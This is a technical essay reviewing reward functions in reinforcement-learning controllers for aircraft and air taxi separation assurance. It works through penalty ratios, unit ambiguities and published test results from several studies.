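The separation minimum here is 3 nautical miles, rather than the 5 typical en route. Every aircraft has the same reward, though rewards could differ between aircraft in later work in this line.

The proximity penalty is 0.085 per step at 3 nautical miles, falls to 0.05 just inside 10, and drops to zero at 10. Following another aircraft at 8 nautical miles is legal, yet doing so for 200 seconds incurs the same total penalty as one step of lost separation. The penalty is not potential-based, so it may change which policy is best.

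The distance penalty probably does no harm in fast crossings. Two aircraft crossing at right angles at 480 knots each have a relative speed of about 11 nautical miles a minute. If they pass 3.5 nautical miles apart, they spend about eight steps within 10 nautical miles of each other, for a total penalty of a little over 0.5. If they fly through the same point at the same time, they are too close for about half a minute and incur the full penalty two or three times, so the legal course has a much smaller total penalty. The totals are more of a concern after a merge, where one aircraft may follow another down the same route for many minutes.

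The penalty doesn't depend on where the aircraft are going, so the earlier head-on pair, 8 nautical miles apart, is penalized 0.06 per step, less than the 0.07 for the parallel pair at 6. The agent can still learn the difference because the return includes the −1 that follows, but the shaping term doesn't help it do so.

### What the 99.97% counted

Brittain and Wei tested the controller on two sectors in BlueSky, an air traffic simulator from TU Delft. One sector had three routes with two intersections, and the other had two routes that merged. In each episode, 30 Boeing 747-400s entered the sector four to six minutes apart. Brittain and Wei then ran the trained policy for 200 more episodes in each sector.

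The reported conflict resolution rates of 99.97% at the intersections and 100% at the merging point are based on counts of aircraft, not conflicts. On average, 29.99 of the 30 aircraft (99.97%) left the first sector without losing separation. Aircraft that never came near another also count as successes.

The reported standard deviation of 0.141 would result from 199 perfect episodes and one in which two aircraft lost separation. The missing 0.03% is therefore most likely a single loss of separation among 6,000 flights.

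The 100% success rate comes from 200 episodes, so a true failure rate of up to about 1.5% of episodes remains plausible (the usual 95% bound is 3 divided by the number of trials). The traffic was also thinner than "extreme high-density", the paper's description, at least along each route, since aircraft flying four minutes apart at 480 knots are separated by 32 nautical miles. Brittain and Wei suspected that in some arrangements no choice of speeds would keep the aircraft apart. They proposed alerting a human controller in those cases, but did not explain how the system would recognise them in time.

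### A price on speed changes

The 2019 network could take in only a fixed number of neighbouring aircraft, and its reward did not discourage needless speed changes. *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Brittain, Yang and Wei, 2020) addresses both problems with a controller called D2MAV-A. Its attention network learns how much weight to give each neighbour and combines their information into a fixed-length summary, so the controller can handle any number of them.

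The new reward subtracts 0.001 whenever the controller orders an aircraft to accelerate or decelerate. A thousand such orders carry the same total penalty as one step of lost separation. Ignoring discounting and the proximity penalty, a speed change therefore raises the expected reward if it cuts the chance of a step of lost separation by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

The tests again used 30 aircraft, now Airbus A320s, and 200 episodes in each of three sectors. The table gives the average number of aircraft that left the sector without losing separation. D2MAV, the predecessor, processes data on neighbouring aircraft one after another, and D2MA uses data on only the five closest.

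| Controller | Sector A | Sector B | Sector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2MAV-A | 29.99 | 30 | 30 |
| D2MAV | 29.95 | 29.61 | 29.57 |
| D2MA | 29.88 | 29.93 | 28.76 |
| Random speeds | 17.77 | 10.36 | 17.45 |

The random baseline shows how much of the score needs no skill. With speeds chosen at random, between a third and three-fifths of the aircraft got through safely. The learned controllers still did very well compared with that baseline.

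Brittain and colleagues also sent up to 100 aircraft through each sector without retraining, and the success rate held steady. This tested longer runs more than denser traffic, because the interval between arrivals stayed the same.

D2MAV-A ordered far fewer speed changes than D2MAV and kept aircraft apart at least as well. The new penalty is the obvious reason, but the two controllers also differ in their networks and in how they collected experience. Training D2MAV-A again without the penalty would have isolated its effect.

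Anyone rebuilding D2MAV-A from the paper should check one number. The list of settings gives the coefficient of distance as 0.05, ten times its 2019 value. With that coefficient, the proximity term would be +0.05 at 3 nautical miles and +0.4 just inside 10, so three steps spent 9.9 nautical miles from another aircraft would more than make up for a step of lost separation. The text calls the term a penalty, so a missing zero in print is the likeliest explanation. (D2MAV-A later became the subject of stress tests designed to find its failures.)

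### Air taxis over New York

Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden (2023) applied the method to air taxis in *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks*. They worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which had helped develop ACAS X. Their simulated aircraft follow helicopter routes between 29 landing sites in New York City, in lanes at five altitudes from 400 to 1,600 feet. Every four seconds, each aircraft can slow down, speed up, climb, descend, or hold its speed or altitude. The aircraft share one network, trained with discrete soft actor-critic.

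The reward at each step is the sum of three parts:

- −1 for an NMAC, at the usual limits of 500 and 100 feet, or −0.1 + 0.0001d if the nearest aircraft is further away but within 3,280 feet
- −0.001 for a speed change or −0.01 for a climb or descent
- −0.001 in every step, to discourage airborne holding.

The penalty ratios follow directly, leaving discounting aside for now.

| Event | Penalty | Number equal to one step of NMAC |
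|---|---|---|
| Step of flight | 0.001 | 1,000, or about 67 minutes |
| Speed change | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Climb or descent command | 0.01 | 100 |
| Step just outside the NMAC boundary | about 0.085 | about 12, or 47 seconds |

The −1 event penalty applied to a loss of separation in the 2019 and 2020 rewards, but here it applies to an NMAC. Two air taxis 600 feet apart incur only the proximity penalty, and the reward includes no separation minimum. Although the controller belongs to the tactical layer, its largest penalty is for the kind of event that ICAO leaves to collision avoidance.

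The ratio of 100 for a climb or descent matches the one Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos first used for an alert in ACAS X, but they then simulated a range of alert penalties to choose the ratio. In the 2024 conference version of the corridor paper, Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden report tuning each coefficient by hand, one at a time. Their sensitivity tests vary the fleet size, sensor noise, communication and equipment, but not the penalties, so they don't show how many extra manoeuvres it would take to reduce NMACs.

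The proximity penalty also barely rewards changing lanes. If d is the straight-line distance, as the paper defines it elsewhere, an aircraft 1,000 feet behind another at the same altitude receives a penalty of 0.070 per step. Climbing 300 feet to the next lane increases the distance to only 1,044 feet, which reduces the penalty by about 0.0013 per step. The climb command itself carries a penalty of 0.01, which takes about eight steps to offset, so the main incentive to climb has to come from the rare −1 penalty.

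### Metres or feet

The corridor paper gives its distance limits in feet but does not state the unit of d in the proximity term. The formula makes sense only if d is in metres. The outer limit of 3,280 feet is almost exactly 1,000 metres, and −0.1 + 0.0001 × 1,000 is zero, so the penalty shrinks gradually to zero at the limit. With d in feet, the term would reach zero at 1,000 feet and become a reward beyond that.

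| Distance to the nearest aircraft | Term with d in metres | Term with d in feet |
|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | −0.085 | −0.050 |
| 1,000 feet | −0.070 | 0 |
| 2,000 feet | −0.039 | +0.100 |
| Just inside 3,280 feet | 0 | +0.228 |
| Beyond 3,280 feet | 0 | 0 |

A controller trained with the values in the right-hand column would do best by keeping another aircraft just under 3,280 feet away. Five steps (20 seconds) at that distance would more than offset the penalty for one step of NMAC. The controller would look quite safe in testing because the penalty would still encourage it to stay out of the NMAC zone, but it would keep aircraft in the corridors close together when they could be farther apart.

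This calculation uses only the printed formula, so it is not evidence of a fault in the code. The program very likely used metres, since 1,000 metres is a round number. But anyone who copies the coefficients into a simulator that works in feet would get the wrong sign over most of the range, without an error message.

Dividing one distance by another avoids the problem. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, do this for delivery drones over the Dallas area. Their event penalty of 1 applies within 100 metres, and between 100 and 500 metres the proximity term is

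0.1 × [−1 + (d − 100)/(500 − 100)].

The penalty runs from −0.1 at the inner limit to 0 at the outer one, whatever the unit, as long as all the distances use the same one. Ten steps just outside the inner limit, or 30 seconds with three-second steps, carry the same total penalty as one NMAC.

### What holding costs

An air taxi that can almost hover could avoid every NMAC by staying nearly still. The penalty of 0.001 per step is meant to prevent this. On a ten-nautical-mile route, an aircraft flying at the maximum speed of 65 knots accumulates a penalty of about 0.14. At the minimum of 5 knots, the flight takes two hours and the penalty reaches 1.8, well above the penalty for a single step of NMAC.

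With a discount factor of 0.99 and four-second steps, a penalty seven minutes away has only about a third of its weight. The step penalties for an aircraft that holds forever add up to no more than 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1, and those for a normal ten-minute flight add up to 0.078. Never arriving is therefore only 0.022 worse than arriving in ten minutes, about the penalty for two climb commands.

Suppose an aircraft can either hold safely or proceed at once with some risk of an immediate NMAC. Ignoring the other reward terms, holding forever has the higher return once that risk exceeds about 2.2%. This favors safe separation between the two aircraft, but an air taxi's battery limits how long it can hold, and the reward has no term for that. A larger step penalty would discourage holding more strongly, but it would also make the controller accept more risk of an NMAC to avoid holding.

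Sharifi and colleagues give each flight a deadline. Their step penalty is only 0.0001, but a drone still flying after 18 minutes receives −1, the same as for a near mid-air collision (NMAC), and leaves the simulation. If a drone near its deadline must choose between certain lateness and flying through traffic to arrive on time, flying through traffic has the higher expected return even at a 90% risk of an NMAC. This choice may rarely arise in their scenario, where the time limit could be generous, but the reward alone doesn't rule it out.

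### Results in the corridors

Brittain and colleagues evaluated the corridor controller on 100 randomly chosen three-hour periods of traffic, with fleets of 100 to 500 aircraft. They measured the risk ratio against traffic in which every aircraft just follows its flight plan. For comparison, they trained a version of D2MAV-A that could change lanes.

The new controller had the lower risk ratio at every fleet size. It did better with noisy position reports than D2MAV-A did with perfect ones. In a fleet of 100 with at least 95% of the aircraft equipped, its risk ratio was 0.05, so about one in twenty of the NMACs that would otherwise have happened still did. The risk ratio does not measure the number of NMACs per flight hour, which depends on how dangerous the uncontrolled traffic was.

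D2MAV-A was safer when no more than 75% of the aircraft had the controller. This matters because any real introduction would probably involve a period of mixed traffic. Brittain and colleagues suggest that D2MAV-A may adapt better to aircraft that don't cooperate.

The new controller also trained on 2.36 billion steps of experience, compared with 256 million for D2MAV-A. Its advantage could come from the algorithm, from about nine times as much training, or from both. Neither explanation would tell us whether the penalties are well chosen.

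About 91% of the learned controller's choices were to hold speed or altitude, which Brittain and colleagues take as a sign that it manoeuvres only when necessary. With a choice every four seconds, the other 9% amount to an average of one manoeuvre command about every 44 seconds for each aircraft. Automated air taxis might cope with that rate, but Brittain and colleagues propose first using the system to recommend actions to today's human controllers. A person handling ten aircraft would have to give an instruction every four or five seconds, so this use would need a much larger penalty on commands.

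Speeding up accounted for 5% of choices and slowing down for 0.5%, an imbalance the paper attributes to the step penalty. The published results are inconsistent about altitude. The text reports that the controller preferred to climb and explains why, but the conference version's table of actions lists descents as 2.8% of choices and climbs as 0.7%.

### Rewards based on predicted conflict

Distance is a crude measure of danger, and some later designs rely on it less. *Simulation Framework for Tactical Separation Assurance Service using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yarramreddy, de Alvear Cárdenas and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward built at NASA for a drone that turns to avoid one other drone, with no penalty for the distance between them. At each step, the drone gains reward for progress toward its destination and loses some for the energy it uses. When the episode ends, it receives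 0.75, minus 0.5 if the conflict was still unresolved a minute before impact, and minus a penalty for any extra energy.

The progress term comes close to potential-based shaping, since a drone that turned back would lose the reward it had gained. But the list of weights gives no units for distance or energy, so a reader cannot work out how much energy the drone should use to avoid a late resolution. Yarramreddy and colleagues trained on 150 encounters to show that the software worked, and they say training had not converged, so the results are too preliminary to judge the reward.

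Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, go further in replacing distance with prediction. They worry that earlier controllers learned particular sectors too well, such as D2MAV-A, which took a route number as an input. Their controller describes other aircraft only by their position and movement relative to the aircraft it controls, and it trains on pairs of routes that cross at random angles. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and raises, lowers or holds the speed of air taxis once a second.

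The reward switches between three situations:

- With no conflict predicted, the aircraft gains a reward that is highest at its desired speed.
- In a conflict, it incurs a penalty that depends on the time left, plus another if separation is already lost.
- In an NMAC, it incurs a penalty of 100 and the simulator removes it.

Aziz and Wei describe the conflict penalty as proportional to the "normalized time-to-intrusion". Read literally, that would punish a distant conflict more than an urgent one. Their formula does the opposite. With T as the predicted time to a loss of separation and L as the length of the prediction, the penalty is proportional to

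(L − T)/L.

If the controller looks 120 seconds ahead, this gives 0.25 for a loss 90 seconds away, 0.75 for one 30 seconds away, and 1 at the moment of the loss. The penalty is rightly larger for more urgent conflicts. The term for lost separation rises the same way, from 0 at the separation minimum of 5 nautical miles to 1 at 500 feet.

The formula for the NMAC penalty puts a minus sign in front of a weight that the text sets to −100, so read literally, an NMAC would earn a reward of +100. The trained controllers almost never had an NMAC, so the program almost certainly used the intended sign.

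This design correctly gives no penalty to the parallel aircraft in the earlier example, which have no predicted conflict, and a large penalty to the head-on pair. The switch also acts as a penalty, because an aircraft loses its whole speed reward as soon as a conflict is predicted, even one at the far end of the prediction horizon.

The 2023 reward penalizes every step in the air, whereas this one rewards every step without a conflict, so it can favor holding over leaving the sector. An aircraft with a desired speed of 60 knots and a maximum of 120 receives the full speed reward at 60 knots and half of it while hovering. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one-second steps, hovering for a long time is worth 50 full rewards, while flying at the desired speed and leaving the sector in 30 seconds is worth 26.

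So the best policy under this reward may be to linger near the exit. Aziz and Wei remove any aircraft that is more than 20 minutes late, but at this discount factor a limit that far in the future has almost no effect on the discounted sum of rewards. Their results don't show whether the trained controllers lingered, but Aziz and Wei suspect that the larger networks over-optimised the speed reward.

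They compared networks with one, two and three layers with an attention-only network from Brittain and Wei's later work. The tests covered the training sector and three new layouts, including one with randomly generated routes. The table gives averages over all four.

| Measure | Attention only | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMACs per episode | 0.027 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.037 |
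| Lost separation per episode, summed over pairs | 19 minutes | 11 minutes | 19 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Time near the desired speed | 57% | 70% | 65% | 72% |

The transformers with one, two and three layers were trained with the same reward function, yet the three-layer version kept closest to the desired speeds and had by far the most NMACs. The penalty ratio determines which policy is best, but training stopped after 200 updates, when some networks had evidently come closer to that policy than others.

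The one-layer controller had only one NMAC in about 500 episodes, but its aircraft spent an average of 11 minutes per episode closer than the separation minimum. On the randomly generated routes the figure was 26 minutes, slightly worse than the attention-only network's 25. On those routes the simulator also removed aircraft that had lost separation and could brake to a stop, which probably made both results look better. Five nautical miles is a demanding minimum for slow air taxis that can only change speed, and Aziz and Wei attribute much of the result to the aircraft's inability to turn or climb.

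Other designers leave such cases to a different system. The learned controller in *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors* (2026) has no hard constraint on separation minima, so tactical interventions may be necessary when two aircraft come too close.

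## Bonuses for arrival and the price of a loss of separation

An arrival bonus discourages an aircraft from holding forever more directly and strongly than a small penalty for each step in the air. Sharifi and colleagues give a delivery drone this bonus when it gets close enough to its destination, then remove the drone from the simulation. The reward in *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors* also includes a one-time bonus for reaching the goal. However, an arrival bonus can offset the penalty an aircraft receives for flying too close to others.

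In *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a bonus for arrival to train a controller called Diffusion-AC. It steers one aircraft to a waypoint in a simulated en-route sector measuring 400 km by 400 km. The other aircraft fly straight along twelve airways and never give way.

### How a diffusion policy proposes manoeuvres

At each step the aircraft can turn 5 degrees either way, speed up or slow down by 50 knots, and climb or descend one flight level, or leave any of these unchanged, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Diffusion-AC chooses among them using diffusion, the technique many image generators use to turn random noise into structured output. It starts with 27 random numbers, one per combination, and a network removes the noise in ten passes, using data on the aircraft, its waypoint and the three nearest intruders.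 The results become probabilities, and the aircraft flies the most probable combination.

In training, the network learns to reproduce a target distribution in which the probability of combination a is proportional to

exp(Q(a)/τ),

where Q(a) is the critic's estimate of the return and the temperature τ sets how strongly the distribution favours the best option. If a left turn and a descent have nearly equal values, both keep a high probability. Each decision starts from fresh noise, so repeated runs in the same situation can produce different manoeuvres. In three hand-built conflicts, Li and colleagues found at least two clusters of successful opening manoeuvres each time, whereas PPO mostly settled on one.

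It is less clear that diffusion makes the difference. The PPO baseline chose headings and speeds from continuous, single-peaked distributions, but any network that outputs 27 probabilities can give high values to two of them, even without diffusion. Varied candidate actions also don't correct a bad reward, because the critic ranks them all by that reward.

### Four losses against a timeout

In their account of the experiments, Li and colleagues give this reward:

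- +1.0 for arriving without an NMAC
- −0.001 for each step
- −0.5 for each loss of separation (10 km at the same flight level), after which the flight continues
- −1.0 for an NMAC (0.2 km), which ends the episode
- about −0.5 for leaving the airspace or for still flying after 1,000 steps.

Without discounting, a flight that arrives after 300 steps with four losses of separation scores 1.0 − 0.3 − 2.0 = −1.3. A flight that never loses separation but runs out of time scores −1.0 − 0.5 = −1.5. The flight with four losses therefore scores higher, and it would take a fifth loss to reverse the order.

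The penalty for timing out is so large that even a near mid-air collision (NMAC) at step 100 scores better, at −1.1, or −1.6 if the simulator also penalizes the loss of separation before it.

This problem does not arise if a slightly longer route avoids a loss of separation. Arriving without a loss after 400 steps scores 0.6, far better than either flight above. One loss lowers the score as much as 500 steps of delay, so a flight with a loss scores higher only when every safe option delays the aircraft by more than that or prevents it from arriving. Such situations are rare in light traffic but might occur in dense traffic, where a controller is most needed.

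Discounting further limits when it is worth accepting a loss of separation in order to arrive. Training used γ = 0.99, so a bonus 300 steps away has only 5% of its weight. For an aircraft m steps from its waypoint, arriving is worth 1.1 × 0.99ᵐ more than flying on forever, including the step penalties it avoids. That exceeds the 0.5 penalty for an immediate loss of separation only when m is 78 or less. An optimal policy for this reward would therefore accept a loss of separation in order to arrive only near the end of the flight.

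### Which reward the program used

The published results don't fit this reward. In light traffic, every Diffusion-AC flight arrived, taking 258 steps on average. A flight of that length should earn about +0.74 before any separation penalties, but the results table gives an average "goal reward" of −96.

A different reward, defined earlier in the paper, fits better. At every step it subtracts the squared distance to the waypoint and 0.01, plus 0.5 for each intruder that is too close. The safety scores also suggest that the penalty applies at each step. In light traffic, 2 flights in 1,000 lost separation and none had an NMAC, yet the average safety reward was −0.15. Those two flights must have lost about 75 points each, or 150 penalties of 0.5.

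If the program did use something like this, the trade-off is much worse than the worked example suggests. The goal penalties average about 0.37 per step, so one step of lost separation is penalized as much as 1.3 steps of extra flying. Crossing another aircraft's path with two steps in breach would score higher than a detour that keeps separation but adds three steps, and that choice comes up all the time in ordinary traffic.

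An NMAC early in the flight would also score higher than a safe arrival, because the penalty is only 1 point and the episode ends before the distance penalties add up to nearly 100. The trained policies clearly didn't steer toward collisions, perhaps because a target 0.4 km across is too hard to find by chance or because the program's reward differed from both printed versions. It would be worth asking for the code before reusing this reward.

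### Would the tests reveal the trade?

Li and colleagues compared Diffusion-AC with PPO, TD3, Rainbow-DQN and Safe-DQN-X. TD3 is an actor-critic method designed for continuous actions, Rainbow-DQN learns a value for each action, and Safe-DQN-X uses separate networks for safety and progress. They tested each method in 1,000 episodes with 24, 36 and 48 intruders. With 24 intruders, aircraft controlled by every method except TD3 arrived in every episode without a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The table gives the results with 48 intruders.

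| Method | Arrived | Lost separation at least once | NMAC | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-AC | 94.1% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| PPO | 93.3% | 10.7% | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| Safe-DQN-X | 91.2% | 7.2% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| Rainbow-DQN | 90.3% | 11.3% | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| TD3 | 4.3% | 27.1% | 8.0% | 87.7% |

Diffusion-AC had 60% fewer near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than the next best method, but its NMAC rate was still one flight in 83. The table does not report the spread across training runs.

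"Arrived" includes flights that lost separation on the way, and the loss column counts each flight once, however many losses it had. The paper doesn't report how many flights arrived without a loss of separation. Every NMAC is also a loss of separation, so by subtraction, at most 1.6% of Diffusion-AC's flights and 4.3% of PPO's lost separation without an NMAC. Flights that lost separation and still arrived were therefore uncommon in these tests. The paper doesn't include a second training run with a different loss penalty, which would be needed to show whether the reward caused any of these cases.

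Aircraft arrived about equally often under PPO and Diffusion-AC, but PPO had five times as many near mid-air collisions (NMACs) and almost no timeouts. PPO also collected more reward during training, about −80 per episode against −110, although its test scores were slightly lower. Choosing between the two by training reward would therefore have led to the less safe controller.

Two other figures are hard to reconcile with the description of the simulator. An airliner at 800 km/h crosses 400 km in half an hour, or 60 of the stated 30-second steps, yet flights in light traffic took 258 steps. Either they flew very long detours or the steps were shorter. If aircraft passed one another at random distances within 10 km, about one loss in fifty would be an NMAC. In the dense test, the share was more than two in five for Diffusion-AC and three in five for PPO. The policies' behaviour or the way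 the program counted made the closest passes far more common than they would be by chance.

### Scoring outcomes or every step

A designer can keep an arrival bonus from offsetting the penalty for a loss of separation by giving the bonus only to aircraft that stay separated. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023) gives −100 if the aircraft comes within 1,000 metres of another, −10 if it stays clear but misses its original path, and +100 if it stays clear and returns to the path. Every safe outcome therefore scores higher than every unsafe one.

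But the ranking only settles which choice is better when the outcomes are certain. Suppose an aircraft can either stay clear and miss its path, for a score of −10, or try to return with probability p of coming too close to another aircraft. Trying to return has an expected score of 100 − 200p, which is better than −10 whenever p is below 55%. So even though the three scores are in the right order, their spacing can still reward the aircraft for taking a large risk.

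Outcome scores are also sparse, so agents learn from them slowly. The clearest comparison of sparse and dense safety terms comes from robotics. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target past two pillars it could not observe. All versions of the reward penalised distance from the target, time and contact with a pillar. Some also penalised proximity within 80 mm of a pillar's surface.

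With the dense proximity penalty, collisions stopped in all 30 training runs, and in half of them by the first check at 15,000 steps. Without it, collisions had stopped in only 21 of 30 runs by the end of training at 150,000 steps. Removing a separate reward for progress toward the target made almost no difference to collisions, but the remaining reward still included distance to the target.

The proximity penalty lengthened paths by about 19%. At the end of training, the arm reached the target in 93.5% of attempts with the penalty, compared with 99.0% without it. Hao states that the penalty is not potential-based and is meant to change the optimal policy.

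### Raising the penalty for a loss

The obvious fix for the reward in the worked example is a much larger penalty for losing separation. Without discounting, any penalty above 2.5 would rank every clean flight, even a timeout, above every flight with a loss. At a penalty of 2.5, however, a 300-step flight with an 80% chance of one loss still has a higher expected score than a clean timeout. For the aircraft to choose the timeout over a 1% chance of a loss, the penalty has to reach 220, which is 440 times its present value.

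The other reward terms then need adjusting. If the NMAC penalty stays at 1.0, it is far smaller than the penalty for the loss of separation that precedes it. If the loss-of-separation penalty also applies at every time step, an agent can reduce its total penalty by causing an NMAC, which stops the per-step penalties. Terms that penalize delay lose nearly all their influence, including the step penalty that Brittain and colleagues added to discourage airborne holding.

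A large, rare penalty also makes the critic harder to train. Diffusion-AC's critics learn by reducing squared errors, so an unforeseen penalty 440 times as large produces a gradient about 440 times as large. In the dense test, 2.8% of flights lost separation. If each loss of separation lasted one step, only about one in 84 training batches of 128 steps would contain one. Most updates to the network would therefore be small, with an occasional very large one.

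Li and colleagues didn't vary the loss penalty, but two of their experiments come close. In one, they lowered the temperature τ from 1 to 0.1, which affects the target distribution in the same way as multiplying every reward by ten. NMACs fell from 1.20% to 0.88%, while arrivals fell from 94.1% to 90.9%, which implies that timeouts rose from 4.7% to about 8.2%. There was roughly one fewer NMAC for every eleven additional timeouts.

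The other experiment removed the training curriculum. Normally, training starts with 3 intruders and a separation minimum of 4.5 km, and builds up in twelve stages to 36 intruders and 10 km. With the densest traffic and full penalties from the start, NMACs rose from 1.2% to 2.9% and timeouts from 4.7% to 9.5%. Because both safety and efficiency got worse, this looks more like a failure to learn than a trade-off between them. The traffic and the penalties changed together, so it is unclear which caused the decline.

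Hao tested this directly by penalizing the arm 0.2 for each step inside a pillar. Further runs without the proximity penalty raised this to 5 and 10. The evaluation then used wider pillars than any in training.

| Reward | Smallest clearance in training conditions | Safe arrivals, 30 mm radius (as trained) | Safe arrivals, 55 mm radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
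| Collision penalty 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Penalty 0.2 plus proximity penalty | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Multiplying the penalty by 50 reduced collisions in the training conditions from 6.5% to 1.0%, but it didn't reliably produce a safety margin. With the widest pillars, only 2 of the 10 runs still arrived safely at least half the time. Because the collision penalty is zero everywhere outside the pillar, the best path is still the shortest one that just misses it. A larger penalty makes a margin worthwhile only against the errors the arm meets in training. An air traffic controller does observe the other aircraft, so the result may not carry over in full, but it can't observe a gust or a slow pilot in advance.

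Smaller penalties can be too weak as well. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports a test outside air traffic with penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for breaking a constraint. Violations fell as the penalty rose, but the return was highest at 0.1. (The return came from runs in which a safety filter corrected unsafe actions, and the violations from runs without one.)

In crowded airspace, too much caution can cause the encounters it is meant to prevent. Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated drones that used a table of turn advisories computed for pairs of aircraft. When several intruders were nearby, the cautious version rated each advisory by its lowest value against any one of them, which worked well until traffic became dense.

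| System, at 60 take-offs per km² per hour | NMACs per 1,000 flight hours | Route length compared with a direct flight |
|---|---|---|
| No avoidance | 85.5 | 1.0 |
| Cautious table | 92.3 | 7.7 |
| Table for the closest intruder only | 29.0 | 1.3 |
| Cautious table with learned correction | 17.4 | 1.6 |

The cautious drones turned away so often that their routes became 7.7 times as long, and each detour brought them near more traffic. The NMAC rate per flight hour understates the harm because each flight lasted much longer. At a constant speed, a cautious drone would have had about eight times as many NMACs per flight as one that did not try to avoid other aircraft.

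The last row shows the correction, a network trained with a reward that penalises NMACs and movement away from the destination and gives a bonus for arrival. It issued fewer advisories, and NMACs fell by four-fifths compared with the cautious table. Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer also gave the network information about the destination and several intruders at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to the arrival terms alone. The table's excess caution came from how it combined intruders, not from a larger NMAC penalty. Still, a designer who raises the penalty for a loss of separation until delay hardly matters could produce the same long detours, which add risk in dense traffic.

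## Individual, shared and difference rewards when many aircraft interact

An aircraft that avoids one neighbour can create a problem for another. Suppose aircraft A crosses in front of B, and B turns away and comes within 5 nautical miles of C. A started this chain of events but never came too close to another aircraft. If the reward penalises only the two aircraft that lose separation, B and C are penalised but A is not.

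Brittain and colleagues used this kind of reward for D2MAV-A. Every aircraft runs a copy of the same network, so B's penalty also affects how A will fly in future. But the penalty mostly changes what the network does in B's position, even though it would have been better for A to slow down.

An individual reward can account for some of these knock-on effects. Isufaj, Aranega Sebastia and Piera (2021), in *Towards Conflict Resolution with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two networks, one for each aircraft in a conflict, with other traffic nearby. The reward severely penalises any manoeuvre that creates a new conflict within the next 300 seconds. It also penalises complexity, measured by counting the aircraft that the manoeuvre affects, then the aircraft that those affect in turn, with less weight at each step.

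Isufaj and colleagues took their scenarios from 188 conflicts in recorded European traffic and varied these to produce more. The networks solved about 93% of 195 test conflicts, and no new conflicts were observed as a result. When separation was already lost, however, the networks failed in 12 of 15 cases. Isufaj and colleagues suspect that the penalty was then so large that the other reward terms could no longer guide the aircraft out of the conflict.

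The two networks had the same reward and the program assigned them to aircraft at random, yet one turned its aircraft by about 20 degrees on average and the other by about 31. In 83% of solved conflicts, both aircraft turned in the same direction, which can waste much of the turning. For example, if two aircraft on the same heading turn right by 20 and 31 degrees, their new headings differ by only 11 degrees. Isufaj and colleagues doubt that controllers would accept such solutions.

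### One reward for the whole sector

Another option is to give every aircraft the total reward of all the aircraft in the sector. Badea, Groot and colleagues, in *Lateral and Vertical Air Traffic Control Under Uncertainty Using Reinforcement Learning*, did this in a project that grew out of a challenge set by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation. At each five-second step, the reward for aircraft i is

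rᵢ = −10nᵢ + 0.2(0.5 − |driftᵢ|) − 0.001Δvᵢ − 9hᵢ.

Here nᵢ is the number of losses of separation, drift is the angle between the aircraft's track and the direct course to its target, and Δvᵢ is the difference from its preferred speed. The last term applies only in the version that can change altitude, where hᵢ is 1 if the aircraft is on the secondary flight level. The shared reward is the sum

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N

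over all N aircraft still flying. If B loses separation from C, A's reward falls too.

The paper gives the reward for flying straight at the target as +1, but its formula gives +0.1. The formula is probably right, because with drift in radians it also gives about −0.5 for flying directly away, which matches the text. Under the formula, an aircraft flying 22.5 degrees off course loses about 0.08 per step compared with flying straight at the target. It would have to stay that far off course for more than ten minutes to lose as much reward as it would in one step of lost separation, so the reward strongly favours turning over losing separation.

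The policy is a network trained with soft actor-critic. Its inputs include five numbers for each of the two nearest aircraft: the current distance, the expected distance 20 seconds later, the position along two axes and the relative heading. Four more inputs describe the aircraft's own speed, preferred speed and direction to the target. The network uses these fourteen inputs to choose a heading change of up to 22.5 degrees either way and a speed change. All aircraft use the same network.

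A shared reward makes it hard to work out which aircraft's action caused which part of the total, a problem called credit assignment. With ten aircraft flying straight to their targets, G is about +1 per step. If one of them turns by 22.5 degrees, G falls by 0.08. If two others lose separation on the far side of the sector, G falls by at least 10, more than a hundred times as much. An aircraft that observes only two neighbours therefore learns from a reward that also depends on the other nine, and most of the variation in that reward is unrelated to its own choices. Badea and colleagues warn that this problem can slow learning or even make a policy worse.

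### Results with the shared reward

The tests used randomly generated sectors in which aircraft could turn and change speed instantly. The paper gives their area as 125 to 250 square nautical miles, which can't be right, because the longest flights lasted about 20 minutes at 400 to 500 knots and so covered about 150 nautical miles. Sides of 125 to 250 nautical miles would fit better, and would make the traffic less than a hundredth as dense as the printed area implies.

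| Training | Test | Losses of separation per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 10 aircraft, turns and speed | 10 aircraft | 0.52 |
| 10 aircraft, turns and speed | 20 aircraft | 7.22 |
| 10 aircraft, altitude added | 10 aircraft | 0.88 |
| 20 aircraft, altitude added | 20 aircraft | 1.48 |

Most losses of separation were mild, with the aircraft still 4 to 5 nautical miles apart. But when Badea and colleagues doubled the traffic without retraining, losses rose fourteenfold. The number of pairs that could meet rose only about fourfold, from 45 to 190, so each pair became roughly three times as likely to lose separation. Training with 20 aircraft brought losses down to 1.48. That version could also change altitude, but it seldom did.

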